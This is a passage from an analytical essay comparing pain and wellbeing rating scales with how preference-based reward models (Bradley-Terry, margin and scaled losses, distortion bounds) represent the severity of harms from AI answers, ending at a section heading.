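A fall from 60 to 40 becomes only 8 points on the new scale, while a fall from 100 to 90 becomes 28. When Kersten and colleagues applied the conversion to a trial of two knee operations, the average fall in pain shrank from 23 mm to 7 mm for one operation and from 27 mm to 8 mm for the other.

These figures probably exaggerate the stretching at the ends. The highest and lowest possible scores are always hard to place with a Rasch model, because someone who gives the top score could have any amount of pain beyond the last threshold. Few patients were near the ends, since their averages for the week ran from 27 to 97. The method also bases distance on how well people can tell cases apart, which Stevens thought a poor guide. Even if the figures are accurate, the table doesn't describe a logarithmic scale, which would stretch the top and squeeze the bottom.

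Kersten and colleagues cite one result that is more direct evidence against a logarithmic scale. Among people with injured limbs, the smallest change that mattered to patients was 13 mm when their pain was below 34 mm, but 28 mm when it was 67 mm or more. If patients need a roughly constant percentage change before it matters, that change should be the same number of millimetres everywhere on a logarithmic scale, but should grow with pain on a linear scale, as it did here. But the answers varied widely, and a change that matters to a patient isn't quite the same as one the patient can just detect.

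### Spacing the labels by magnitude

A labelled magnitude scale is meant to correct the unequal steps by moving the words. Researchers use magnitude estimation to measure how strong a sensation people mean by words such as "weak", "moderate" and "very strong", and place each word on a line at a height proportional to its average estimate. On the usual version, "moderate" is about a sixth of the way up and "very strong" is about halfway. *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?* (Wodak 2018) describes a method for pain words in which people squeeze a hand grip to express each word and match it to the loudness of a tone, instead of giving numbers. Researchers calculate the word's position from the two sets of responses. The procedure is slow, and clinicians rarely use it.

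Better spacing doesn't make words mean the same thing to everyone. Bartoshuk and other researchers ran into this problem with supertasters, people who taste some substances much more intensely than others do. *Measuring Magnitude* describes one comparison in which supertasters experienced twice as much sweetness as other people, but ordinary scales did not show the difference. The researchers detected it by magnitude matching, in which people compare a taste with something unrelated, such as a sound. Supertasters match tastes to louder sounds than nontasters do.

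*Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* describes an attempt to get the same benefit from a single scale. The researchers changed the top label of an existing labelled magnitude scale to "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind", creating the general labelled magnitude scale. When 100 people used it to rate tastes and tones, the results resembled those from magnitude matching.

The wrong label at the top of a rating scale can even make a difference between two people appear reversed. In this invented example, two people taste the same drink, and each divides the scale evenly from 0 to 100.

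| | Supertaster | Nontaster |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness perceived | 60 | 40 |
| Strongest taste imaginable | 120 | 50 |
| Strongest sensation of any kind | 200 | 200 |
| Score if the top is the strongest taste | 50 | 80 |
| Score if the top is the strongest sensation | 30 | 20 |

The supertaster perceives more sweetness than the other person but gives it a lower score on the taste scale. The general scale ranks the two people correctly because both imagine an equally strong sensation at the top. Similarly, Snyder, Bartoshuk and colleagues (2014) state in *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale* that comparisons of how much different groups like a food are valid only if the groups' most extreme likes and dislikes have nothing to do with food.

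That condition is harder to meet for pain. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* gives a hypothetical example in which a child with a skinned knee and a patient with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, both rate their pain at 7. When they rate it against a bright light, the patient stays at 7 and the child drops to 3. The comparison works because the light has little to do with either person's history of pain. But the general scale still has an upper limit, the strongest sensation of any kind, and many people asked to think of that sensation will probably think of a pain. Those who have suffered most may think of a worse one.

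### The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis

Some people think that ordinary pain scales greatly understate how bad the worst pains are. Gómez-Emilsson (2019) argued in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* that these scales are best read as logarithmic. One of his examples is the sting index of Justin Schmidt, an entomologist who let more than 80 species of insect sting him. Schmidt rated a honeybee 2, a harvester ant 3 and a bullet ant 4, and said that each level was about ten times as painful as the one before. Schmidt could define his own scale that way, but patients who rate a toothache from 0 to 10 aren't told to treat each point as a tenfold increase.

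Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) made the idea testable in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. They hypothesize that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that these extremes are common enough to matter for policy. On the rival view, which they call constrained valence, the most intense experiences are at most ten times as intense as the mildest, or anything beyond that is too rare to matter.

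The researchers surveyed people in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Of 110 responses, they removed 13 that seemed to come from bots or people who were not answering seriously, which left 97. Respondents described their most intense pains and pleasures and rated them on a slider from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. They then said how many times worse their worst pain was than their second worst, and answered a similar question about pleasure.

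The median stated ratio was 2 for both pain and pleasure. Most people's slider scores implied a smaller ratio than the one they stated. For example, scores of 10 and 8 for two pains imply a ratio of 1.25. Excluding ambiguous or inconsistent answers, the stated ratio was higher than the implied one for 86% of 65 people on pain and 88% of 64 on pleasure.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that about six doublings would take the mildest experience to one 100 times as intense (strictly, six give 64 and seven give 128). But the survey asked only about the top of each person's range, and the gap between the two most extreme cases in a set is often larger than the gaps lower down. Still, most adults have had far more than seven painful experiences, so the average step could be much smaller than a doubling and still produce a hundredfold range.

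Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also ran simulations in which 1,000 imaginary people each drew 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences from either a normal distribution or a lognormal one, which produces extreme values more often. The lognormal ratios matched the survey better in all three cases. However, they first rescaled every set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, which removes the ratios' actual size, so that 1, 1.1 and 1.5 become identical to 1, 2 and 6. The lognormal pattern could also come from the question, because answers could not sensibly fall below 1 but had no upper limit. If a few people exaggerated, the answers would have had a long upper tail whatever their pain had been like.

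Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge many of the weaknesses, including exaggeration, poor memory and difficulty with numbers. They asked for ratings before ratios, which was the conservative order because people who had just given a 10 and an 8 might have felt bound to give a matching ratio. They call the support for their hypothesis tentative and recommend a larger survey. In *Review of Log Scales* (2022), Gómez-Emilsson wrote that the general picture had held up but the precise quantities remained uncertain.

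### Do large ratios make the scale logarithmic?

Even if the hypothesis is right about how intense the worst pains are, it doesn't follow that people report pain logarithmically. Someone can divide a scale evenly up to the worst pain imaginable and still underestimate how bad that pain is. A linear scale can also cover a hundredfold range. On a slider with one decimal place, 10 is 100 times the lowest score above zero, 0.1.

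The mismatch between stated ratios and slider scores is also weak evidence of a hidden range of pain. If Birnbaum is right that people make one kind of comparison and express it in differently spaced numbers, that would explain the mismatch without a hidden range. Rule and Curtis's correction for how people use numbers would explain only part of it, since the correction reduces a stated ratio of 2 to about 1.6, still above the 1.25 in the example.

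Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, gives a reason to expect linear reporting. He treats answering a survey as a cooperative conversation in which people want to be understood, and the most natural interpretation for both sides is that each step on the scale is the same size. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cite a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute in which 56% of participants said they used a wellbeing scale linearly. That is only a small majority, and the survey asked how people judge their lives as a whole, not how they rate extreme pain such as cluster headaches.

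Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that both sides may be right about different parts of the scale. People might use it roughly linearly up to about 8, then fit all worse pain into the last two points. They call this a kink, and recommend that analysts check whether their conclusions would hold if the range from 8 to 10 covered as much experience as the range from 0 to 8. Under that assumption, a drug that reduces pain from 10 to 8 does as much good as one that reduces it from 8 to 0. The survey results are compatible with a kink but can't show where it is, because nearly all the scores were near the top.

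### When unequal steps change a conclusion

Wodak argues that nobody is entitled to assume without evidence that the steps on these scales are equal, and that the numerals encourage people to assume it anyway. He does not claim to know the scales' true shape, but he gives a reason to suspect that the steps grow. A scratch on the finger is more than no pain, so it should get a 1, but agony, which gets a 10, is worse than ten scratches.

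Wodak applies this to a study in which patients reported their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during a colonoscopy. Kahneman had added up such reports to get each patient's total pain, and concluded that people's memories give too much weight to the worst moment. Wodak compares one patient, whose reports add up to 68.1 and never exceed 8, with an invented patient whose reports add up to 27.2 but include one minute at 9. If each point means ten times as much pain as the point below it, one minute at 9 equals ten minutes at 8, and the second patient suffered more. Remembering the second procedure as worse would then be accurate, though the totals make it look like a bias.

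In *Well-Being Measurements and the Linearity Assumption*, Larroulet Philippi (2023) agrees that the steps on a scale have not been shown to be equal but thinks Wodak overstates the consequences. If only the step from 8 to 9 is unusual, and it is ten times as large as the others, the second patient's total rises to 36.2, still far below 68.1. That step would have to be about 42 times as large as the others to reverse the comparison. Larroulet Philippi also finds that a comparison of average life satisfaction in Denmark and the United Kingdom holds unless the first three steps of the scale are at least 86 times as large as the last seven.

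This is a useful test for any average of ratings, and harm ratings could easily fail it. Under the severities assumed for the four example answers, the step from C (dosage advice that could kill one person) to D (a contribution to mass deaths) is about 1.1 million times as large as the step from A (a curt reply) to B (bad tax advice). Unequal steps are therefore far more likely to reverse a comparison between two AI models than a comparison between Denmark and the United Kingdom.

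Wodak suggests replacing the numbers with letters unless there is evidence that the steps are equal, so that nobody is tempted to add them up. Larroulet Philippi replies that letters would discard too much information. Researchers may know that the steps are similar in size, or that they grow roughly tenfold, but letters would imply that they know only the order.

### From felt pain to judged harm

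Harm ratings have the same problem with the top anchor. A rater who pictures a house fire and one who pictures a pandemic will understand "catastrophic" differently. Bartoshuk's remedy also makes sense for harm. If the top label refers to the worst harm of any kind, a rater has less reason to judge bad tax advice only against other tax advice. As with loudness, finer steps alone will probably not help much, since patients seem to have used even a 100-millimetre line unevenly.

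Other parts of the dispute don't carry over to harm ratings. Only the patient can feel the pain, so nobody else can check the score against it. A rater who judges dosage advice is estimating its effects on other people, and may be wrong in a way that a doctor could point out. Larroulet Philippi draws a related distinction between loudness experiments, which compare people's answers with a physical quantity, and wellbeing scales, which concern the link between people's answers and their own feelings. A curve found in one therefore need not appear in the other. Harm with countable victims is more like loudness, because a developer can compare ratings with the number of people hurt.

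Pain and the harms an answer could cause also differ in their possible range. Even under the heavy-tailed hypothesis, the proposed minimum range for one person's experience is only a hundredfold, and a nervous system must have some limit. The number of people an answer could harm is limited only by the world's population. Evidence that patients use a pain scale fairly evenly would therefore do little to show whether raters can use the same kind of scale for both one death and a million.

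Counting works less well for harms such as humiliation, grief or the loss of someone's trust. A developer can count how many people an answer humiliates, but still has to decide how bad each humiliation is. A rater has to guess how the other person feels, and the only available check is to ask people who have been through something similar. Those people would have the same difficulties with the scale as patients in pain.

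## What pairwise comparisons reveal about severity

People can often say which of two humiliations was worse even when they cannot put a number on either. Pairwise comparisons seem to avoid the ceiling effect because they have no top category. A rater who gives the highest harm score to both C (dosage advice that could kill one person) and D (a contribution to mass deaths) can still choose D as worse when comparing them directly. This choice doesn't show how much worse D is. Unless raters add a label such as "significantly better", developers have to infer the size of the difference from how often raters disagree.

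### Distance from disagreement

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out this method in 1927. He assumed that the impression a thing makes on people varies a little from one occasion to the next. If two weights are nearly equal, the lighter one will sometimes feel heavier. If one is much heavier, this will almost never happen. The share of people who choose the heavier weight therefore indicates how far apart the two are, in units of the random variation. The method doesn't need a physical quantity, and Thurstone soon applied it to attitudes, for example by having people compare statements about capital punishment.

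The Bradley-Terry model uses the same idea with a slightly different assumption about the random variation. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

where r is the reward. Rearranging the formula gives the reward gap that corresponds to any preference rate:

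r(y) − r(y′) = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share of raters who prefer y | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 |

To fit a reward model, developers adjust it to minimise a loss, which for each comparison is

ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and falls to 0.01 when the winner's reward is 4.6 higher than the loser's. It rises steeply if the model gives the loser the higher reward.

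All this assumes that the gap in severity is the same in two pairs of harms if raters disagree about them equally often. Fechner made a similar assumption about sensation, and Stevens rejected it. The assumption is even less plausible for harm, since raters can agree almost completely on which of two harms is worse whether the difference is trivial or grave.

### Spelling errors and lethal advice

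Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly every rater would choose the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both the same reward gap.

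Collecting more comparisons does little to separate the two pairs. Suppose n people compare the same two answers and all prefer the same one. If the true gap is g, the probability of this result is

(1 / (1 + e^(−g)))ⁿ

The probability of a unanimous result keeps rising as the gap g grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The data can only rule out gaps that are too small. If we reject every gap that makes such a result less than 5% likely, the smallest remaining gap is about ln(n/3) when n is large.

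| Unanimous comparisons | Smallest gap not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 30,000 | 9.2 |

The negative number in the first row means that one comparison can't even establish which answer most people prefer. The other rows apply equally to the spelling error and the lethal advice.

Mistaken clicks also limit how large a gap pairwise comparisons can measure. If raters press the wrong button 1% of the time, the better answer can't win more than 99% of comparisons, and the estimated gap in log-odds can't exceed 4.6, however severe the harm is. To tell a 99% preference from a 99.99% preference, a developer would need about 300 comparisons of the same pair, with almost no mistaken clicks.

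Real datasets contain far fewer comparisons than this. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) notes that raters typically compare each answer with another only once. A dataset with N answers then has N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires on the order of N log N. The Bradley-Terry model has more data per item at Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Its ranking of 130 models used more than 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average.

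### What sets the size of the gap

With so few labels, unanimity is common even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer it about half the time. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if training fitted such data perfectly, the reward gap would be infinite and the policy would never give the losing answer, however strong the KL penalty for moving away from its starting point.

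In practice, developers stop training before the reward gap gets very large, or regularise the model by penalising large rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the resulting imperfect fit is crucial to keeping the final policy close to its starting point. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities drifting toward 1 as a common failure, and adds a loss term to limit the gap.

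These measures make the gap finite, but its size still doesn't reflect severity, because each setting gives the spelling error and the lethal advice the same gap. If a developer adds a penalty of 0.005g² to the loss for a pair with a unanimous preference, the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.4. With a penalty a tenth as strong, it is lowest at 5.2. With no penalty, the gap in the simplest case grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3.

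A reward model scores an answer from its text, so comparisons between other answers also affect the score. If dangerous dosage advice has lost in thousands of comparisons, the model may give a new example of it a very low score. That score depends on how often and how consistently such advice lost, and on which answers it lost to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a model may learn crude lessons about refusal or format and miss subtler ones about truthfulness.

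A large gap between two reward scores doesn't even reliably show which answer is better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model ranked 433 pairs in a standard test the wrong way round. In those pairs, it scored the worse answer higher by 3.8 points on average and by up to 20. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 20-point gap means odds of about 485 million to one that the higher-scored answer is preferred.

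Comparisons are more informative when a harm competes with something people value. A rater might have to choose between a thorough answer with a mistake about tax and a clumsy answer without one. If raters split evenly, the mistake lowers the reward about as much as the thoroughness raises it. This fits a result in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which proves that it is easier to infer how someone weighs two kinds of mistake when the decisions they face are more uncertain. But if the thorough answer contains lethal advice, raters who notice the danger will choose the clumsy one every time. Their choices show that the danger outweighs the thoroughness, but not by how much.

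### Harms that raters overlook

A mixed vote can also mean that many raters missed something important. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison may be hard because the answers are close in value, or because the difference is hard to detect. The usual comparison data can't generally distinguish the two, and Xing shows that collecting more of it does not solve the problem.

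Suppose 30% of raters notice the error in the dosage advice and always choose the safe answer, while the rest choose at random. The safe answer wins 65% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.6. If 98% of raters notice a spelling error, the correct version wins 99% of the time and the gap is 4.6. The reward model would therefore penalize the spelling error more than seven times as much as the lethal dose.

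This may partly explain why popular medical models aren't always safe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared models' popularity in blinded pairwise comparisons with their performance on safety-critical clinical criteria, and found that some of the most preferred models had substantial failure rates and negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. The models didn't all answer the same cases, so the results are better evidence that preference and safety can diverge than of which model is safest.

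### Placing answers A to D

The four example answers went to four different users, and raters normally compare only answers to the same prompt, so no rater would compare D with A (a curt answer). *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any preference probability. So comparisons within prompts don't even establish that D is worse than A.

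Adding a constant to the severity of every answer to one prompt doesn't change which policy is best, because the policy has to answer every prompt. Only the gap between each bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt matters. The next table assumes that a good answer has a severity of zero, that a quarter of raters don't mind the curt answer, and that raters notice the other harms but click the wrong answer 1% of the time.

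| Bad answer | Severity | Share who prefer the good answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, curt answer | 1 | 75% | 1.1 |
| B, wrong tax advice | 10 | 99% | 4.6 |
| C, could kill one person | 10,000 | 99% | 4.6 |
| D, mass deaths | 10,000,000 | 99% | 4.6 |

Avoiding D earns exactly as much reward as avoiding B, and only about four times as much as avoiding A.

Developers could try to recover the distances with a chain of intermediate cases. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, so raters could compare C with something slightly worse, then compare that with something worse still, and so on up to D. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gaps along the chain add up to the gap between C and D. Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to compare answers that are close in reward, because the possible error in an estimated gap contains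 the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. This factor is 4 when p is 50%, about 100 when it is 99%, and about 10,000 when it is 99.99%.

Suppose that whenever one harm is twice as severe as another, 75% of raters pick it as worse, which is a gap of about 1.1 in log-odds. If D is a thousand times as severe as C, they are about ten doublings apart, so a chain with nine intermediate cases would give a total gap of about 11. With 100 comparisons for each link, or 1,000 altogether, the margin of error would be about 1.4 either way. If raters compared C and D directly, they would have to pick D in about 180,000 comparisons without exception just to show that the gap was at least 11.

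The chain avoids saturation, but it doesn't recover the assumed severities. By the same rule, the gap from A to B is 3.6 and the gap from B to C is about 11. The step from C to D looks three times as large as the step from A to B, but under the assumed severities it is 1.1 million times as large. Like Fechner's method, the chain produces a logarithmic scale. A developer could convert the scale back into severities by treating every 1.1 points as a doubling of severity, but would need other evidence that a 75% preference corresponds to a doubling.

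The result also depends on how precisely the cases are described. If the descriptions give numbers of deaths, almost everyone will say that 2,000 deaths are worse than 1,000, and probably that 1,001 are worse than 1,000. Each comparison would then show close to the maximum difference, and the sum of those differences would depend mainly on how many intermediate cases the developer had written. Vaguer descriptions of the same harms would produce more disagreement and a smaller sum.

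### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that the problem extends beyond the Bradley-Terry model. If an algorithm learns only which of two answers to a prompt is better, it cannot always choose the available model that the developer likes best, however many comparisons it receives.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

1. Models M and N behave identically except on two prompts. M gives the better answer to a question about drug doses, and N does a better job of polishing a letter. The algorithm must choose one of them.
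2. Two developers agree that M's dosage answer and N's letter are the better ones. The first developer cares more about the dosage and prefers M overall. The second cares more about the letter and prefers N.
3. Because they agree about every prompt, the two developers label every pair of answers the same way. Their datasets are identical, no matter how many pairs they label.
4. The algorithm receives the same data and the same two models from both developers, so it makes the same choice for both.
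5. If it chooses M, it fails the second developer. If it chooses N, it fails the first.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which one model fixes a critical medical error and another does slightly better on two other prompts. The medical fix is worth 100 and the other two improvements are worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, although the first is far more valuable. This problem remains even if the rater judges every answer perfectly, unlike the problem of raters overlooking harms. It also doesn't depend on disagreement between raters, because the theorem is about one developer's preferences at a time.

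The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often training goes wrong. An algorithm that is right for almost every developer still counts as a failure if it is wrong for one. In the example, few people would care more about the letter than the dosage. A system that had already learned this from its training text could choose M, even though the comparisons don't favor M.

There is also no conflict if one available model is better on both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that conflicts do arise. They tracked the loss on 100 test comparisons while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it started.

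The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If the developer compared M and N as whole models, that would also be ordinal information, and it would settle the question immediately. But Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a rater might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose chatbots. They propose instead asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer to each prompt.

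### When raters want different things

Comparisons lose more information when developers pool them from people with different preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could give users to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and 2 means users may get only half the utility they could have had.

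They assume that each user's utilities run from 0 to 1 and that the user prefers y to y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−c(u(y) − u(y′))))

where u is the user's utility and c measures how reliably the user's choices follow it. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c / 2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

which is about 1.1 when c is 1, 2.5 when c is 5, and 5 when c is 10.

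The proof relies on a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose a chatbot can give a recipe with or without an allergy warning. For the 11.2% of users who have allergies, the recipe is worth 1 with the warning and 0 without it. The other users find the warning slightly annoying, so for them the recipe is worth 0 with it and 0.05 without it. If c is 5, users with allergies choose the warning 99.3% of the time and the others choose it 43.8% of the time. Overall, each version wins half of the comparisons, so the data favor neither. But the average utility is about two and a half times as high with the warning (0.112) as without it (0.044).

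The problem gets worse as people choose more reliably, because pooled comparisons convey intensity only through people's inconsistency. If someone with a slight preference often picks the other answer, while someone with a strong preference rarely does, the strong preference has more effect on the total. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that perfectly reliable choices reveal nothing about intensity.

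The lower bound becomes very large if the range from 0 to 1 has to include mass deaths. If D sets the length of the scale, B's severity is one millionth of it. If raters preferred a harmless answer to B 90% of the time, c would be about 2.2 million, and no method could guarantee a distortion below about 1.1 million.

When c is large, standard RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about c, twice the theoretical minimum, even with no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point. With a limit, the worst case grows exponentially with c. According to Gölz and colleagues, this can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the choice the policy faces. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to standard RLHF, achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture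 of answers that no other available mixture would beat on average in a head-to-head vote.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by how often they would beat a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues note that this matches the Borda count, a voting rule that tends to reward broad acceptability over strong support. They also report that many developers reduce several raters' votes on a pair to a single majority verdict before fitting the model. A 51% preference then looks the same as a 99% preference, which discards the disagreement that Thurstone's method uses to infer distance.

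Sometimes no set of rewards can fit the pooled votes, because most people may prefer answer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each person is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, if their preferences can take any form. Xing found more cyclic voting in Chatbot Arena's data than chance would explain.

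Real losses can be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured how well the resulting choices satisfied different groups. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their own method, which can give different groups different answers. However, the test did not include an option that some people favoured and that was catastrophic for others.

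Brodkey and colleagues also prove that their method's distortion within a group approaches 1 if nearly everyone in the group shares a favourite answer that the policy is free to give. This matters for extreme harms because people who recognise lethal advice mostly reject it. Pooling is therefore more dangerous when an answer seriously harms a few people and slightly benefits everyone else, as in the allergy example, than when everyone can see that it might kill thousands. For harms that everyone rejects, saturation still causes the main loss.

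### The case for comparisons

Comparisons remain popular because they avoid some of the worst problems with scores. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that earlier researchers avoided asking for cardinal judgments because they expected noise, inconsistent use of the scale and more mental effort. Raters who compare answers do not have to agree on what counts as a 3 or a 4. The strict and sparing raters in the threshold model gave different scores to the same answers, but they would make the same choice between any two. Jurors whose dollar awards differ a hundredfold can still agree about which of two companies behaved worse.

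Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. If its scores rise whenever the true rewards do, the highest-scoring answer is also the best one. This is a good argument when a system generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the best. It does not cover a choice between policies that do well on different prompts, which is the situation in Whitfill and Slocum's proof.

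Developers might also get more information about severe harms by changing the question they ask raters. Raters usually choose the better of two answers, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. When they used ten reward models to score one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", the scores were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones. With "best" in the prompt, the pattern reversed.

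Christian and colleagues also compared the models with 1.8 million human choices from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. The models agreed only weakly with people about the order of the 100 highest-ranked items (a rank correlation of 0.19), and hardly at all about the 100 lowest (0.08). People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models placed it considerably higher. Asking raters which answer is worse might improve the ordering of severe harms, but they did not test this by training a reward model on such choices.

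## Adding degrees of preference to comparisons

Raters can also say how much better the preferred answer is. Many developers already collect this information, usually as three or four verbal labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". This takes little extra effort, and it lets a reward model treat a spelling error differently from lethal advice even when all raters prefer the alternative in both cases. How much information about severity is kept depends on how developers convert the labels into reward gaps.

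### Margins

Meta used such labels for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters chose the better of two answers and marked it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta then subtracted a margin m from the reward gap in the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)))

With a margin of 3, a reward gap of 3 has the same loss (0.69) as a gap of zero without a margin, so training pushes the two rewards further apart. Meta tried two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model and measured how often the model gave the preferred answer the higher score.

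| Label | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains are small, and accuracy only measures whether the model scored the preferred response higher. The margins also split the rewards into a high and a low cluster, which Meta warned could affect later training.

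Meta did not report the same test for its separate safety reward model, but it did report how often that model's scores matched raters' preferences. They matched 94% of the time when raters preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one, but only 60% of the time when both answers were unsafe, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A choice between dosage advice that could kill one person (C) and a contribution to mass deaths (D) would belong to the second group. But many of Meta's unsafe pairs may have been nearly equal in severity, so the low figure doesn't prove that the model would fail to distinguish C from D.

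Suppose one prompt produces three answers as harmful as B (wrong tax advice), C and D. A rater would call B "significantly better" than C, and also "significantly better" than D. With the large margins, both pairs get a margin of 3. If the reward model starts by scoring all three answers equally, training pushes each pair apart with a force of

1 / (1 + e^(−3)) = 0.95

compared with 0.5 if there were no margin. The push is identical for the two pairs, although under the assumed severities the difference between B and D is about a thousand times the difference between B and C.

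If raters also compared C directly with D, they would presumably call C "significantly better", and the margins between B and D would add up to 6. But the step from C to D would then equal the step from B to C, and raters would have to judge pairs in which both answers are terrible.

Meta later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling". That is a sensible reason if the goal is average accuracy, but we can infer little from it about rare, severe harms. Equal steps between labels are still used. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the default margin is the number of the label.

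### Giving strong preferences more weight

The most direct comparison of these methods is Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Raters had seven options. They could call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which counted as 1, 2 or 3, or choose "Neither response is valid". They could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely for differences.

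The raters had also scored each answer separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is good evidence that comparisons can separate answers that a short rating scale leaves tied.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, with Meta's margin loss, and with a new scaled loss:

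m × ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

Here m multiplies the whole loss, so a "much better" pair has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" pair. The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Its safety questions test whether a model prefers an answer that refuses an unsafe request to one that complies.

| Loss | Overall accuracy | Safety accuracy |
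|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 94.6% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The safety gains can't come from learning which harms are worse, because the training data contained no unsafe content. A model trained only to predict helpfulness ratings also scored 94.6% on safety. When Wang and colleagues used the three losses to train chatbots with direct preference optimisation, the chatbots scored almost the same on Arena Hard, a test of helpfulness (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9).

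The two methods also produce only modest differences in reward. With the earlier penalty of 0.005g² on a reward gap of g, which limits a unanimous binary preference to a gap of 3.4, graded labels give these gaps:

| Label | m | Gap with margin loss | Gap with scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Better | 2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Much better | 3 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

The gap for the strongest preference is about 1.4 times the gap for the weakest with the margin loss, and about 1.2 times with the scaled loss. A developer could choose larger values of m, but the labels don't indicate how large they should be.

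The way Wang and colleagues cleaned their data would also obscure severe harms. Three to five people labelled most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar labels. If four people think a fluent answer is slightly better, and a fifth notices that it contains a lethal dose and calls the other answer much better, this method discards the fifth label. The researchers also excluded every "Neither response is valid" label, which they intended for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. That is reasonable for helpfulness, but in a safety dataset it could remove the comparisons between C and D that would teach a reward model to separate them.

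The cleaning did improve raters' agreement on direction and strength, from 0.489 to 0.878 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Developers who keep unusual labels in case they contain a warning will also keep many careless ones.

### Labels as estimates of agreement

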